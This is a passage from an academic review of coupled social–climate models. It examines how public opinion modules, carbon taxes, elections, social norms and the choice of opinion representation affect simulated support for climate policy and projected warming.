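In Lackner and colleagues' model, a coal miner is no more likely than a nurse to lose work because of a carbon tax, whereas real closures concentrate job losses in particular towns and trades. When they raised the turnover rate, which spreads unemployment across more people, the model produced fewer supporters, fewer opponents and more neutrals. Concentrated, long-lasting unemployment would probably produce more committed opponents than their main results show.

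The interface also leaves out most of a carbon tax's effect on household budgets. The tax lowers real wages in DSK, but the opinion module has no incomes or energy bills, so even a doubling of heating costs doesn't reduce support for the tax unless people lose their jobs. A "climate dividend", a lump-sum payment to households funded by the tax, raises support only indirectly, by keeping up spending, which protects jobs, and by slightly speeding up the switch to green energy.

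DSK also represents one EU-like economy rather than individual countries, so in the policy simulations Sweden and Greece have the same change in unemployment and the same energy mix. For the green share, Lackner and colleagues fitted the module using the share of renewables in each country's final energy consumption, but DSK supplies the green share of generating capacity.

A more detailed model of the economy would remove some of these problems. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) describes a prototype from INET Oxford, an economics research institute. The prototype builds its population from survey data and calculates income and wealth for each of thousands or millions of simulated people. An opinion module attached to this model could respond to individual job losses or higher bills without needing a random draw.

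### How a household changes its mind

A household in the module opposes climate policy, is neutral or supports it. Once a year the module adds up five influences:

*p* = unemployment + climate evidence + fossil lobbying + green lobbying + a neighbour's opinion

The household moves one step with probability |*p*|, towards support if *p* is positive and towards opposition if it is negative. The influences have four strengths between them, because fossil and green lobbying share one.

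| Influence | What it adds to *p* | Fitted strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Plus or minus the strength, if a randomly chosen neighbour is more supportive or more opposed | 0.127 | 0 to 0.246 |
| Climate evidence | The strength times perceived warming in °C | 0.255 | 0.152 to 0.361 |
| Unemployment | The strength, if the household is unemployed | −0.145 | −0.608 to 0 |
| Lobbying | Minus the strength if a fossil campaign reaches the household, plus the strength if a green one does | 0.019 | 0 to 0.081 |

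People perceive warming by comparing the present with the previous two to eight years, following the shifting baseline of Moore and colleagues. Each industry's campaign reaches a random share of households equal to the industry's share of energy capacity. If fossil plants provide 80 per cent of capacity, the fossil campaign reaches 80 per cent of households.

Take an unemployed person who perceives 0.2°C of warming, hears only from the fossil lobby and talks to a more supportive neighbour. Then

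*p* = −0.145 + 0.255 × 0.2 − 0.019 + 0.127 = 0.014

so this person has a 1.4 per cent chance of moving towards support that year. For an employed person in the same position, the unemployment term disappears and the chance is 15.9 per cent. The neighbour matters about as much as the job:

| Neighbour's opinion | Employed person | Unemployed person |
|---|---|---|
| More supportive | 15.9% towards support | 1.4% towards support |
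| The same | 3.2% towards support | 11.3% towards opposition |
| More opposed | 9.5% towards opposition | 24.0% towards opposition |

Lackner and colleagues found that social influence accounted for the largest part of opinion change in their preferred policy scenario. It amplifies outside influences on opinion, as when people who lose their jobs turn against climate policy and then influence neighbours who are still at work. Without outside influences, it would only make the largest camp grow until everyone agreed.

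### What the surveys could determine

Lackner and colleagues fitted the four strengths to five Eurobarometer waves from 2011 to 2019. They ran the module from the 2011 survey with 50,000 random combinations of strengths and recorded the simulated shares of supporters, neutrals and opponents in 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019. They then used these simulations to estimate which strengths were likely to have produced the surveyed path of opinion. They tried eight statistical methods and chose a machine-learning technique called a random forest because its estimates best reproduced the surveys.

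With these estimates, the simulated EU-wide shares typically differed from the real ones by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for a forecast that opinion would never change. The improvement is real but modest, since the module has four adjustable strengths and had to match only four later surveys. Errors within individual countries were larger, at between 9 and 14 points in Slovakia, Cyprus, Latvia and Greece, and partly cancelled out in the EU total.

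The published validation compares the module with the same 2011–2019 surveys, so it does not show how well the module forecasts opinion. Lackner and colleagues also cross-validated their estimation methods on simulated data, which tests whether a method can recover known strengths but not whether the equations describe real people.

The intervals in the table above also make the estimates look more certain than they are. Lackner and colleagues cut off three of the random forest's intervals at zero because the model allows each influence to work in only one direction. The original intervals ran from −0.004 to 0.246 for social influence, from −0.608 to 0.326 for unemployment and from −0.032 to 0.081 for lobbying. Climate evidence is the only influence whose direction this method could establish from the data. Even that result depends on the method, since another technique that also beat the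 no-change forecast put the strength of climate evidence at 0.005 instead of 0.255.

The team also ran regressions on 96,649 individual answers from the same surveys. Unemployed people were not significantly less worried about climate change than other people. Within each country, concern was lower when national unemployment had been higher in the previous survey. The module could reproduce this national pattern through conversations between neighbours, but it assumes that the unemployed change their minds first, which the regressions did not detect. News of a recession, or fear among people who still have jobs, could produce the same pattern.

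The evidence for lobbying is more indirect. Public concern rose as a country's green energy share grew, and Lackner and colleagues use that share as a stand-in for the power of green lobbyists. But public concern could also lead countries to build more wind farms.

The surveys measured worry about climate change and did not ask the same people about a carbon tax, so the fall in "support" that the model projects is strictly a fall in worry. Respondents rated the seriousness of the problem from 1 to 10. The module counts those who answered 10 as supporters of climate policy, those who answered 6 to 9 as neutral, and the rest as opponents. Counting only answers of 10 as support guards against people who exaggerate their concern to make a good impression. But it still misclassifies a miner who thinks climate change is extremely serious and opposes the tax, or a voter who is mildly worried and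 would gladly accept one.

### Support falls, then recovers

Lackner and colleagues simulated 133 policies for 2020 to 2050. In 25 of them the government imposes only a carbon tax, with one of five starting dates and one of five rates of increase. For the nine most ambitious taxes, they added 27 policies in which the government returns some of the revenue to households, and 81 in which it also subsidises green power plants.

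In the model, a tax steep enough to meet EU climate targets caused an unemployment crisis. Between 2020 and 2035, the steepest tax, which started in 2020, led to an average of 16 per cent more opponents and 3 per cent fewer supporters than a very low, late tax or none. Later, employment recovered, green companies had more lobbying power than fossil ones, and support rose above the level in the low-tax scenarios, where fossil plants and their lobbyists survived. Over the full thirty years, average support hardly differed between the steepest tax and the mildest.

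The fitted strengths show how this happens. For a neutral person, the average yearly change in opinion, counted in steps, equals *p*. Suppose warming continues at 0.025°C a year, which makes perceived warming about 0.1°C. The table gives the average push on 100 neutral people before their neighbours influence them, for three illustrative stages of a transition:

| Stage | Unemployment | Green share of capacity | Net steps towards support per year, fitted lobbying | The same, with no lobbying effect |
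|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 5% | 20% | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Slump | 20% | 20% | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| After the transition | 5% | 100% | +3.9 | +2.0 |

With lobbying at its fitted strength, the public moves towards support almost five times as fast after the transition as before it. Without lobbying, the rate only returns to its earlier level when the slump ends, and nothing offsets the support lost during the slump.

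The policy that won the most support combined the steepest tax, starting in 2020, with a subsidy covering 80 per cent of green investment, and paid the remaining revenue to households. The subsidy shortened the slump by speeding up the replacement of fossil plants, and the payments kept up demand. The same package did worse when it started in 2035.

Lackner and colleagues describe the later recovery as a positive social tipping point, but the term fits only loosely. A system that crosses a tipping point normally keeps changing on its own. In these simulations, the tax continues to replace fossil plants regardless of public opinion, which follows the economy.

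### How much rests on lobbying

To test their conclusion, Lackner and colleagues set each of the four strengths to the lower or upper end of its interval, which gives 16 combinations. They added the fitted values as a seventeenth case and ranked all 133 policies by total support for each. The ambitious package came first in nine of the 17 cases, and all nine had a positive lobbying effect.

Lobbying is at its upper end in eight of the 16 combinations and at zero in the other eight, so only nine of the 17 cases have a positive lobbying effect. The ambitious package therefore won in exactly those nine cases. In the four cases with no lobbying effect and a strong unemployment effect, the winner was a very weak tax introduced very late, which fails to meet the climate targets, and the ambitious package did much worse. In the four cases with neither effect, the ambitious package did only slightly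 worse than the winner.

The recommendation thus depends on an influence that was indistinguishable from zero in the data. It may still be right, since fossil fuel companies have spent heavily on casting doubt on climate science and a zero effect would be surprising, but the evidence for a positive effect comes from outside the fit. The model also assumes that the energy industry spends a constant sum on lobbying, divided between the two sides in proportion to their capacity. A company threatened with closure might spend more as it shrinks, which would delay the recovery.

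Of the equations in these climate models, this one is also the closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that companies could turn the profits of automation into influence over public opinion. In both, a group's economic weight determines how much it can persuade people. Surveys from 26 countries over eight years were not enough to measure the strength of that link for energy companies.

The initial fall in support depends partly on how the modellers sorted the survey answers. When they lowered the thresholds, counting answers of 9 and 10 as support and only answers of 4 or below as opposition, the early spike in opponents disappeared. The steep tax still produced the most opponents until the recovery began, and the ambitious package still came first. The package also kept its lead when they refitted the module with biased assimilation or with a reluctance to abandon the most common opinion,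 though neither change improved the fit.

### Why opinion does not change the tax

The coupling between the two models is one-way, so opinions never change the tax. Even if the public turned sharply against it in 2027, the government would keep raising it on schedule.

Lackner and colleagues did not let opinion influence the tax, so that they could isolate how the economic effects of a policy change public support. They argue that this influence would alter the path of the policy but not how people respond to a given policy. That is reasonable for the question they asked, but it means the model cannot show whether the recovery would ever happen, because a government might abandon the tax during the slump. They acknowledge this and consider it too risky for policymakers to count on opinion turning in time.

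The global climate is almost as unresponsive as the tax. Emissions from outside the EU are exogenous, so even a successful European transition has only a limited effect on the warming Europeans experience. The climate term in the opinion equation grows by 44 per cent between 2020 and 2050 even if the EU meets its targets. The balancing loop that drives the small models described earlier hardly operates here.

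More elaborate agents do not by themselves make policy respond to opinion. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) places agents run by language models in a simulated economy, where they form opinions from their own experience as well as from conversation. Taxes and redistribution still follow fixed rules whatever the agents think, and the paper lists this as a limitation for studying political pressure.

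### Three ways to let opinion set policy

A coupled model needs an equation that converts public opinion into policy, and modellers have chosen very different ones. In *Co-dynamics of climate policy stringency and public support*, Konc, Drews and colleagues (2022) used a rule that never loosens policy. Each year, if a majority finds the current climate policy acceptable, the government raises its stringency by a fixed percentage, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They justify this by pointing to France, which froze its carbon tax after the 2018 protests but did not cut it, although they also mention that Australia repealed its carbon price.

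Konc and colleagues model an economy with a clean industry, a dirty one, and households that differ in income. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on dirty goods such as heating. Simulated people judge a policy by how it affects them, how it affects inequality and whether it meets the emissions target. The researchers estimated the weight of each consideration from a survey of 2,004 people in Spain. In the model, people also influence others with similar politics.

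The interface between the economy and the public is cleaner than in DSK. The model uses household preferences for which total consumption doesn't depend on how income is distributed. The economy can therefore be solved for one representative household and the result divided among individuals afterwards, without guessing who bears the cost. The drawback is that the labour market always clears. Nobody becomes unemployed against their will, so the mechanism behind the early loss of support in Lackner and colleagues' model cannot occur.

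The two models also differ in which use of carbon tax revenue gets the most support. In Konc and colleagues' simulations, average support on a scale from 0 to 1 reached 0.76 when the revenue was returned in equal payments to everyone, 0.66 when it was used to cut taxes on labour, and 0.62, the lowest of the options tested, when it was spent on cutting emissions. In Lackner and colleagues' simulations, a package with a large green subsidy got the most support. A subsidy in DSK ends the slump sooner and strengthens the green lobby, whereas green spending in the Spanish model is money that households don't get back. Konc and colleagues note that surveys often find green spending more popular than other uses of the revenue. People in their model judge a policy by its actual effects, while survey respondents may not realise how much a tax alone would reduce emissions.

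In the model, a tax that starts low and rises steeply wins more support than one that starts higher and rises slowly, because people are slow to revise an opinion they formed early. However, the comparison covered only tax paths that kept majority support every year. The rule always raises the tax on those paths, so the comparison gives little evidence about what happens after a government loses that support.

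Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt (2024), in *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party*, allowed complete reversal. They added elections to DSK. Every four years a Green party with an ambitious climate policy competes with a Brown party that has none. When the Greens are in power, their chance of winning the next election is

0.5 + 0.04 × warming in °C − *b* × (unemployment above its no-policy level) − *b* × (rise in unemployment since the previous term) − *c* × (consecutive terms in office)

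When the Brown party governs, the last three terms change sign. The warming term gives the Greens a 12-percentage-point advantage at 3°C. The estimate of *b* comes from US unemployment figures and betting odds on US presidential elections. The value of *c*, which represents voters' boredom with a government, is much less certain.

They tested a carbon tax high enough to keep warming below 2°C if it stays in place. It pushed unemployment to 17.6 per cent in 2024–2028, compared with 4.4 per cent without it. They ran the simulation with the Greens always in power, with a coin toss deciding each election, and with the equation above:

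| Who governs | Warming with the high carbon tax |
|---|---|
| Greens always | 1.8°C |
| Coin toss every four years | 3.0°C |
| Voters respond to unemployment and warming | 3.5°C |

The coin toss accounts for 1.2°C of the 1.7°C difference and the voters' response for only 0.5°C, so interruption causes most of the extra warming. In Brown years the economy recovers, demand for energy rises and the energy company builds fossil plants that can run for 60 years. Paying the tax revenue to firms as a wage subsidy removed most of the slump and the extra 0.5°C, but warming still reached about 3°C because the parties kept alternating.

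A different policy worked better under elections. It combined a ban on new fossil plants, announced 16 years in advance, with a high carbon tax on machine makers only. The energy company prepared for the ban by building green plants early, and unemployment rose less, so the Greens lost fewer elections. Adding a modest carbon tax on electricity and spending the revenue on more green plants gave the fastest transition and the smallest difference between runs with and without elections.

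These results suggest, but do not prove, that the recovery in Lackner and colleagues' model might come too late. The voters in the election model don't hear from lobbyists or from each other, so a shrinking fossil industry cannot improve the Greens' chances. The Brown party also abolishes every climate policy at once, which real governments rarely manage. In effect, one country's elections decide the policy of the whole world, whereas some real governments would usually keep their policies while others dropped them.

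The two groups have started to combine their work. *Integrating public opinion and political dynamics into (agent-based) integrated assessment* (Di Benedetto, Lackner and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DSK in which households with changing opinions vote every four years. A policy can lose votes through its economic effects and win them by strengthening green industries. Modellers need this feedback to find out whether a carbon tax can survive the slump it causes.

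Dávila-Fernández, Proaño and Sordi (2025), in *Low-Carbon Transition Policies, Skill-Driven Inequality, and Endogenous Political Cleavages*, reduced the system to three equations. The first tracks the balance between left and right on economic policy, the second the balance on climate policy, and the third the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers. The carbon tax equals the share of people who favour climate action minus the share who oppose it. If 55 per cent are in favour and 45 per cent are opposed, the tax is 0.1, and if the figures are reversed it becomes a pollution subsidy of the same size (−0.1).

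Such a small model can be solved with pen and paper. With no economic growth, the economic balance *x* settles where

*x* = tanh(*bx*)

where *b* is the strength of peer influence and tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. If *b* is at most 1, the only solution is *x* = 0, an even split. At *b* = 1.1 there are two more, near 0.5 and −0.5, so the public settles into a majority of about three to one on either side. The climate balance can split in the same way. Together they give up to nine equilibria, of which four are stable in the main simulations. Two identical countries with different histories could therefore end up with opposite policies.

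The outcome depends on how people are assumed to react to emissions. Dávila-Fernández and colleagues assume that falling emissions encourage people by showing that action works, which makes the loop from support to tax to emissions reinforcing. If people instead relax when emissions fall, the loop is balancing, and in their example the public ends up evenly divided. They concentrate on the reinforcing version because it allows several stable coalitions. They chose most of the political parameters for illustration, not from data.

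Some simulations in which unskilled workers bore the carbon tax never settled. The tax widened inequality, the public turned against the tax, inequality fell, support returned and the cycle began again. The election model alternates in a similar way, partly because of its four-year timetable and boredom term, whereas this cycle comes only from the public's reaction to inequality.

The effect of a temporary dip in support depends heavily on the conversion rule. Suppose support for a carbon tax falls from 55 to 45 per cent for eight years and then recovers.

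| Model | What happens to the tax during the dip |
|---|---|
| Lackner and colleagues | It keeps rising on schedule |
| Konc and colleagues | It stops rising |
| Di Benedetto and colleagues, if the Greens lose two elections | It disappears for eight years |
| Dávila-Fernández and colleagues | It becomes a small subsidy for pollution |

In an economy like the one in the DSK model, eight years without a tax can leave behind fossil plants that run for decades. The same dip in public support could therefore be harmless under one rule for how governments respond to opinion and disastrous under another. The surveys used to model how people form opinions don't help to choose between these rules, because they contain no information about how governments respond.

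### Linking separate families of models

DSK with an opinion module is one example of linking existing economic and social models. *The power of bridging decision scales* (Filatova, Akkerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that climate researchers should do this more often instead of relying on one model for everything. Integrated assessment models cover the whole world but rely on optimising planners. Computable general equilibrium models follow a shock through markets in dozens of industries, but represent households and firms as a few typical, rational decision-makers. Agent-based models represent more varied people, but take a lot of computation and usually cover only a city or a country.

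In one example of linked models, an integrated assessment model supplies carbon prices to an agent-based model of banks and firms, which calculates the effect on debt, inflation and unemployment. No results return to the first model. In another example, a general equilibrium model and simulated households exchange results every year. The state of the economy limits what households can spend on protection against floods or heat, and their spending and losses change the regional economy.

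The remaining example models how voters influence global climate policy. Simulated voters differ in their finances and in how they perceive climate risk, and their support shapes the negotiating positions of 57 regional governments. The governments negotiate every five years, and their agreement sets emissions cuts that in turn affect voters. Unlike the national models above, this model includes feedback between opinion and policy for the whole world.

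The main practical benefit of linking models is that researchers can reuse ones that they and policymakers already trust. Filatova and colleagues also expect links to reveal effects that cross levels, such as a change in local habits that alters national demand, and to help governments design policies for households, markets and institutions together. They name five difficulties: the models must use compatible concepts, their scales of time and space must match, their software must work together, the combined system needs its own calibration and validation, and researchers from different fields have to understand one another's assumptions.

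A team that wants to avoid these difficulties can extend an existing model or build a new one. Extending a model takes less work. The election version of DSK needed only four added terms to produce a working political system, but it still treated households as a single agent, so they could not disagree with one another. A new "supermodel" could give every process the right level of detail from the start, but it would take years to build and to earn trust, and it might contain so many interacting parts that nobody could explain its results.

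Filatova and colleagues list better predictive power among the benefits of coupling, but they present no test in which a coupled model forecast events better than its parts. Coupling could instead make forecasts worse, because errors in one model become inputs to the next. For example, DSK's excessive swings in unemployment directly affect the opinions of 24,603 households.

Testing each part separately does not show that the connection between them is right. DSK can imitate a business cycle and the opinion module can imitate eight years of surveys, but the data used to fit the module do not isolate what people think of a carbon tax after losing their jobs because of it. A direct test would survey the same people about a climate policy before and after it put some of them out of work.

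## How much the results depend on the way opinion is represented

A modeller has to decide how to represent opinion before connecting an opinion module to another model. The models described so far have used a share of mitigators, a percentage change in emissions, or three camps of supporters, neutrals and opponents. Running one of these models with thousands of parameter values doesn't show whether a different representation would have changed the result. To study this structural uncertainty, researchers have to change the opinion equations, keep everything else the same and compare the projected temperatures.

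### Two opinions or a hundred

In *When Simple is Enough*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested the most common simplification, which divides the public into people who mitigate and people who don't. They compared this binary version with a spectrum of 100 opinions, using two opinion models.

One opinion model was the replicator equation, extended so that people can hold any of *N* evenly spaced opinions between −1 (no mitigation) and 1 (full mitigation). Opinions with an above-average payoff gain followers. The other was a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people move towards both the views of others and their own private view. A person's susceptibility, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. People also give more weight to those whose views are already close to theirs. The researchers paired each opinion model separately with a simple carbon-cycle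 climate model and a model of land divided between forest and grassland, making four combinations.

They measured the difference between the two versions with the relative integrated absolute error:

error = ∫ |*f*₁(*t*) − *f*₂(*t*)| d*t* / ∫ |*f*ref(*t*)| d*t*

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two curves, for example of temperature, and *f*ref is whichever of them serves as the reference. The error is the area between the curves divided by the area under the reference curve. In the climate runs, the calculation starts in 2017, when people in the model begin to respond, and ends in 2200. The researchers varied each parameter in ten steps while keeping the others at their baseline values.

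| Opinion model | Joined to | Usual error | Conditions with larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Climate | Under 15% | None singled out |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | Climate | Under 10% | Very high susceptibility |
| Replicator | Forest | Under 10% | Opinion responds weakly to the forest, or affects it strongly |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | Forest | Very small for forest cover, larger for opinion | Very slow natural loss of forest |

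Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues conclude that the binary version of opinion is a practical substitute for the full spectrum in many conditions, but not all. They recommend the full spectrum when people are highly susceptible, when the ecosystem turns over slowly, and especially near a critical transition. Slow turnover probably matters because a forest that changes little by itself is more exposed to what people do, so any difference in their opinions affects it more.

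### What a 15 per cent error can hide

If the temperature is 3°C above the pre-industrial level, an average error of 15 per cent over 183 years is 0.45°C. Both versions start at the same temperature in 2017, so the gap between them is zero at first. If it grew steadily while the reference stayed near 3°C, an average gap of 0.45°C would mean a gap of 0.9°C in 2200.

The measure can also miss a large difference in what people do. Suppose the public never acts in one version and warming stays at 3°C, while in the other the public turns to mitigation in 2150 and brings warming down to 2°C by 2200. The error is only about 5 per cent, because the two curves are identical for the first 133 years.

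Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't compare the variance or extreme outcomes of the two versions, and that it may miss oscillations and sudden cascades. These omissions are serious in a social–climate model, because sudden change is one of the main reasons to couple society to the climate. The advice to use the full spectrum near a critical transition is also hard to follow, because modellers often build the model to find out where the transitions are.

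The baseline settings make the climate test easier to pass. In the binary replicator version, the published values give mitigators a net advantage of

*f*(*T*) − 2 + 2*x*

where *x* is the share of mitigators and *f*(*T*), the motive created by warming, never reaches 2. The runs start with 5 per cent of people mitigating. While the planet is still fairly cool, that share falls to well under 1 per cent within a few decades. By the time *f*(*T*) is close to its maximum, there is almost nobody left to copy, and mitigation grows far too slowly to matter before 2200. This holds for every social learning rate in the test. A small error there means only that the spectrum version also stayed close to the temperature of a world that does almost nothing. It doesn't show that two categories would give the right date for a transition. Lower costs or weaker norms do let mitigation spread, so some of the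 other runs are more informative.

The Friedkin–Johnsen comparison has a different weakness. Its binary version still simulates each person's opinion on the full scale from −1 to 1, and people still respond to small differences between one another. It rounds opinions only when calculating the average that drives emissions, counting everyone above zero as 1 and everyone below zero as −1. The test therefore measures the effect of this rounding, not how a society with only two possible opinions would develop. The binary version also saves almost no computing time, although saving time is one of the main arguments for binary models.

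Even rounding could in principle make a large difference. If everybody held an opinion of 0.1, emissions would be 45 per cent of their maximum in the spectrum version and zero in the binary one. The small errors suggest that simulated opinions were mostly near the two ends of the scale, or that mild opinions on each side roughly cancelled out. In the forest runs with this opinion model, the two versions also started with different opinions, with everyone neutral in the spectrum runs and half the people at each extreme in the binary runs. Any error in those runs therefore combines the effects of the representation and the starting point.

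The test is still useful because it makes it less likely that the coarse division into two camps, by itself, ruins the simplest models' temperature projections. But it doesn't cover the rest of their structure, including who copies whom and whose behaviour counts as normal.

### A public that stays divided

*From Opinion Polarization to Climate Action* (Satheesh Kumar, Josić and colleagues, 2025) presents a climate model with a full spectrum of opinion. Each of the model's 1,000 people hears from 100 randomly chosen others every year. People give less weight to opinions further from their own. At the baseline setting, an opinion 0.1 away gets a weight of 0.75 and one a full point away gets 0.06. People also hold on to their original views to varying degrees, and random shocks represent events such as a heatwave or a change of government.

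Opinions start in a single cluster around neutral and split within about five years. By 2150 more than half of the population is strongly in favour of mitigation, about 20 per cent is strongly against, and the rest lie in between. The average opinion is 0.31. Emissions are proportional to (1 − average opinion)/2, so they settle at 28 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 31 per cent below their starting level of 40 billion. The binary replicator equation cannot produce this outcome because it has no stable state between full mitigation and none.

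Warming nevertheless stays near 1.5°C in the baseline run, more because of the carbon cycle than the opinion spectrum. The model removes a fixed fraction of the excess carbon dioxide from the air every year, so the temperature can level off while people go on emitting. With UNEP's figure of about 0.02°C of warming for each year of emissions at today's level, 75 years at 70 per cent of that level would add roughly another 1°C.

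Peak warming ranged from 0.7 to 3.2°C as Satheesh Kumar and colleagues varied the response to temperature, and from 0.5 to 4°C as they varied the cost of mitigation. It fell from 2.8 to 1.5°C when they raised a scaling factor, ψ, from 0.1 to 1. They interpret ψ as social learning. The drop of 1.3°C happens to equal the difference between slow and fast learning in Bury and colleagues' model, but this is not evidence that the two models agree about learning, because the parameters do different things. In the published equation, ψ multiplies the whole of a person's next opinion, including the part carried over from the year before. A low ψ therefore makes everybody's opinion milder as well as less responsive, and the average stays close to neutral.

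Random shocks alone raised peak warming by as much as 0.6°C. Satheesh Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that frequent unexpected events obstruct mitigation. The extra warming may partly result from the opinion scale, which is limited to values between −1 and 1. A shock can move a person at either end only towards the middle, so with more people at the top than at the bottom, even neutral shocks lower the average. A model without such limits might not show the effect.

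The researchers did not run a binary version with the same climate and settings, so we don't know how much warming the spectrum itself adds or removes. They also chose the strength of the temperature response and the cost of mitigation by trial and error so that emissions would peak around 2040, as in the RCP4.5 scenario. The baseline temperature therefore can't count as support for the model.

### Whose behaviour counts as normal

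A modeller who includes a social norm must choose its reference group, which can be the whole population or only the people each person knows. Shin and colleagues point out that this choice can change the outcome. Norms based on the population average tend to slow change and promote consensus, while norms based on a neighbourhood or subgroup can lead to polarisation and echo chambers.

A calculation with the replicator equation shows why. It uses two groups of equal size, with 80 per cent of people mitigating in one and 20 per cent in the other, and sets the strength of norms to 1. The advantage of mitigating is then the motive created by warming, minus the net cost, plus (2*x* − 1), where *x* is the share of mitigators in the reference group.

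If people's reference group is everybody, *x* is 0.5 and the norm has no effect on either group. A slight advantage of 0.2 from the other terms is then enough to take both groups to full mitigation, and a disadvantage of 0.2 takes both to none. If people look only at their own group, the norm adds 0.6 in the first group and subtracts 0.6 in the second, so the first goes to full mitigation and the second to none whether the other terms give an advantage or a disadvantage of 0.2.

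| Motive minus net cost | Norm of the whole population | Norm of each group |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | Everyone mitigates: no extra warming | Half mitigate: 0.75°C |
| −0.2 | Nobody mitigates: 1.5°C | Half mitigate: 0.75°C |

The temperatures are the extra warming between 2025 and 2100, calculated from UNEP's figure of 0.02°C a year and ignoring the time opinion takes to settle. Changing the reference group moves the result by 0.75°C. Local norms prevent a consensus, so they increase warming if the whole population would otherwise have agreed to act, and reduce it if the population would have agreed to do nothing.

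Two models of rich and poor people follow this pattern. University of Guelph's *When Group Conflicts Heat Up, So Does Earth* (2021) describes a model in which homophily within each income group and dissatisfaction with the other group's response to climate change make mitigation less likely. Greater homophily and inequality raised peak warming by up to 0.7°C. Policies that got the rich and the poor to communicate reduced warming under a wide range of social conditions, while the benefit of cheaper mitigation depended more on those conditions.

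*Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* joins social equations taken largely from the Guelph model to Shu and Fu's model of the Amazon forest. The rich make up a quarter of the population. A homophily setting of 0 means people give both groups equal weight, and a setting of 1 means they ignore the other group. The modellers measured forest cover after 200 years, not global temperature.

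When warming worried people a lot and the poor felt little resentment towards the rich, raising homophily from 0 to 1 typically lowered forest cover from about 0.8 to 0.5. The poor mitigated in both cases, but with full homophily the rich no longer followed them. When warming worried people less and resentment was stronger, homophily had the opposite effect. Without it, the poor copied the rich in not mitigating, and the forest died. With full homophily, only the poor mitigated, and forest cover settled at about 0.45 in the modellers' example.

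The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. The published equations imply that when all of the poor and none of the rich mitigate, forest cover should settle at nearly three-quarters, not 0.45, at the background temperature in that example. The effect also disappears when the rich make up less than about a tenth of the population, because they are too few to sway the poor.

The advice that governments should bring divided groups together depends on which group persuades the other. In the Guelph model, contact between the groups helped under a wide range of conditions. In the forest model, it could let a reluctant, influential minority stop everyone else from acting. Both models include two income groups, homophily and resentment, so the conclusion can reverse even when the representation of opinion hardly changes.

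### Five regions under one atmosphere

*Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* gives each of five regions its own replicator equation, with its own costs, climate damage and norms. The regions are Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, the OECD countries, and eastern Europe with the former Soviet Union. People in different regions influence each other only through the global temperature, which rises with everybody's emissions.

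In the baseline run, mitigation gains majority support in the first three regions soon after 2030 and in the OECD around 2060. In eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, support falls almost to zero by 2090. A model with one global population would average these regional differences away and could not show a region waiting for the others to act.

Such waiting can reverse the effect of faster learning. With strong norms, the modellers found these peaks:

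| Social learning rate (rescaled) | Peak warming |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 2.8°C |
| 0.1 | 2.5°C |
| 0.3 | almost 3.1°C |

At the fastest rate of social learning, mitigation recovers in Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa before 2030 and slows the warming. The OECD then feels less urgency and delays its response until after 2080. At the slowest rate, Asia's delay alarms the OECD into acting sooner, but too much carbon has accumulated by then. The middle rate gives the lowest peak warming. Faster learning lowered the peak in Bury and colleagues' model of a single population, so their advice to speed up social learning first doesn't apply to this model, which divides the world into regions.

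The 0.6°C difference between the middle and fastest rates measures the effect of learning, not of dividing the world into five regions. To measure the effect of the division, the modellers would have had to rerun the model with the regions merged into one population with the same average settings. They also fitted the social parameters to three standard emissions scenarios, from RCP2.6 to RCP8.5, so the overall temperature range partly reflects those scenarios.

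In one modelled example of regions affecting each other, stronger norms in the OECD cut its support for mitigation in 2100 by close to 100 per cent, and the extra warming raised support in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union by almost 200 per cent. Support there was close to zero in the baseline, so it remained very low even after nearly tripling.

### A minority and a run of bad weather

In the models above, opinion follows a smooth path once the settings are fixed, apart from the shocks in the spectrum model. In *Tipping to Climate Action*, the date of the change in opinion is largely a matter of chance. A tenth of the population always speaks up for climate action. Every extreme weather event temporarily adds 1.4 percentage points to this committed share, and the addition then fades. If the share passes about 31 per cent, everyone else comes round permanently. (The threshold is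 higher than the 11 per cent in the earlier calculation because people here remember 25 opinions instead of three.)

Warming has little effect on the average committed share. An event's effect lasts about 500 days on average. At 1.2°C of warming, the model produces about 4.5 events a year, which keeps the committed share near 19 per cent. At 4.9°C, it produces 6.4 events a year, which raises the share only to about 22 per cent. Society therefore tips only when several events occur close together by chance. Warming makes such a cluster more likely, but much of the warming has already happened by the time one occurs.

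About 40 per cent of the 10,000 simulations tipped by 2100, most of them late. Median warming in 2100 was 4.9°C in the runs that never tipped, and runs that tipped late ended at similar temperatures. A society that tipped around 2030 followed the lowest standard emissions path from then on. When emissions were fixed in advance, random climate variation produced a temperature spread of only about 0.5°C on any one path. The spread was wider in the coupled model because an early or late spell of bad weather could put society on a different path.

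Comparing averages understates how much this representation changes the distribution of outcomes. The average run resembles SSP3-7.0, a high-emissions scenario, but it combines societies that turned early with societies that never turned. A sea wall designed for the average would be built for a future that few of the simulations produced. The measure in the binary test would also miss this spread, because it compares pairs of curves rather than many runs.

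The specific numbers are weak evidence. The modellers aimed for tipping in about half the runs, so the 40 per cent figure is not an estimate of the probability of tipping. Emissions also respond implausibly fast. In a run that tips around 2090, they fall from about 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to below zero in a single one-day time step.

### Running several models side by side

Since no single representation has earned much trust, it makes sense to use several, as Beckage and colleagues proposed. Shin and colleagues suggest that when researchers can't tell from data how to model a concept such as a norm, they program it in several ways that theory supports and see how much the results vary. They also suggest keeping the variants in an open code bank, where specialists in the relevant field would review them.

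Most of the models in this section can't yet be compared in this way. They differ in climate component, starting year, baseline emissions and even main outcome, so a half-degree difference between two of them could come from any of these rather than from how they represent opinion. A fair test would hold all of these fixed and change only the opinion module, as Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues mostly did. The results would also need to include when each society changes course and how widely the runs spread, as well as the average temperature.

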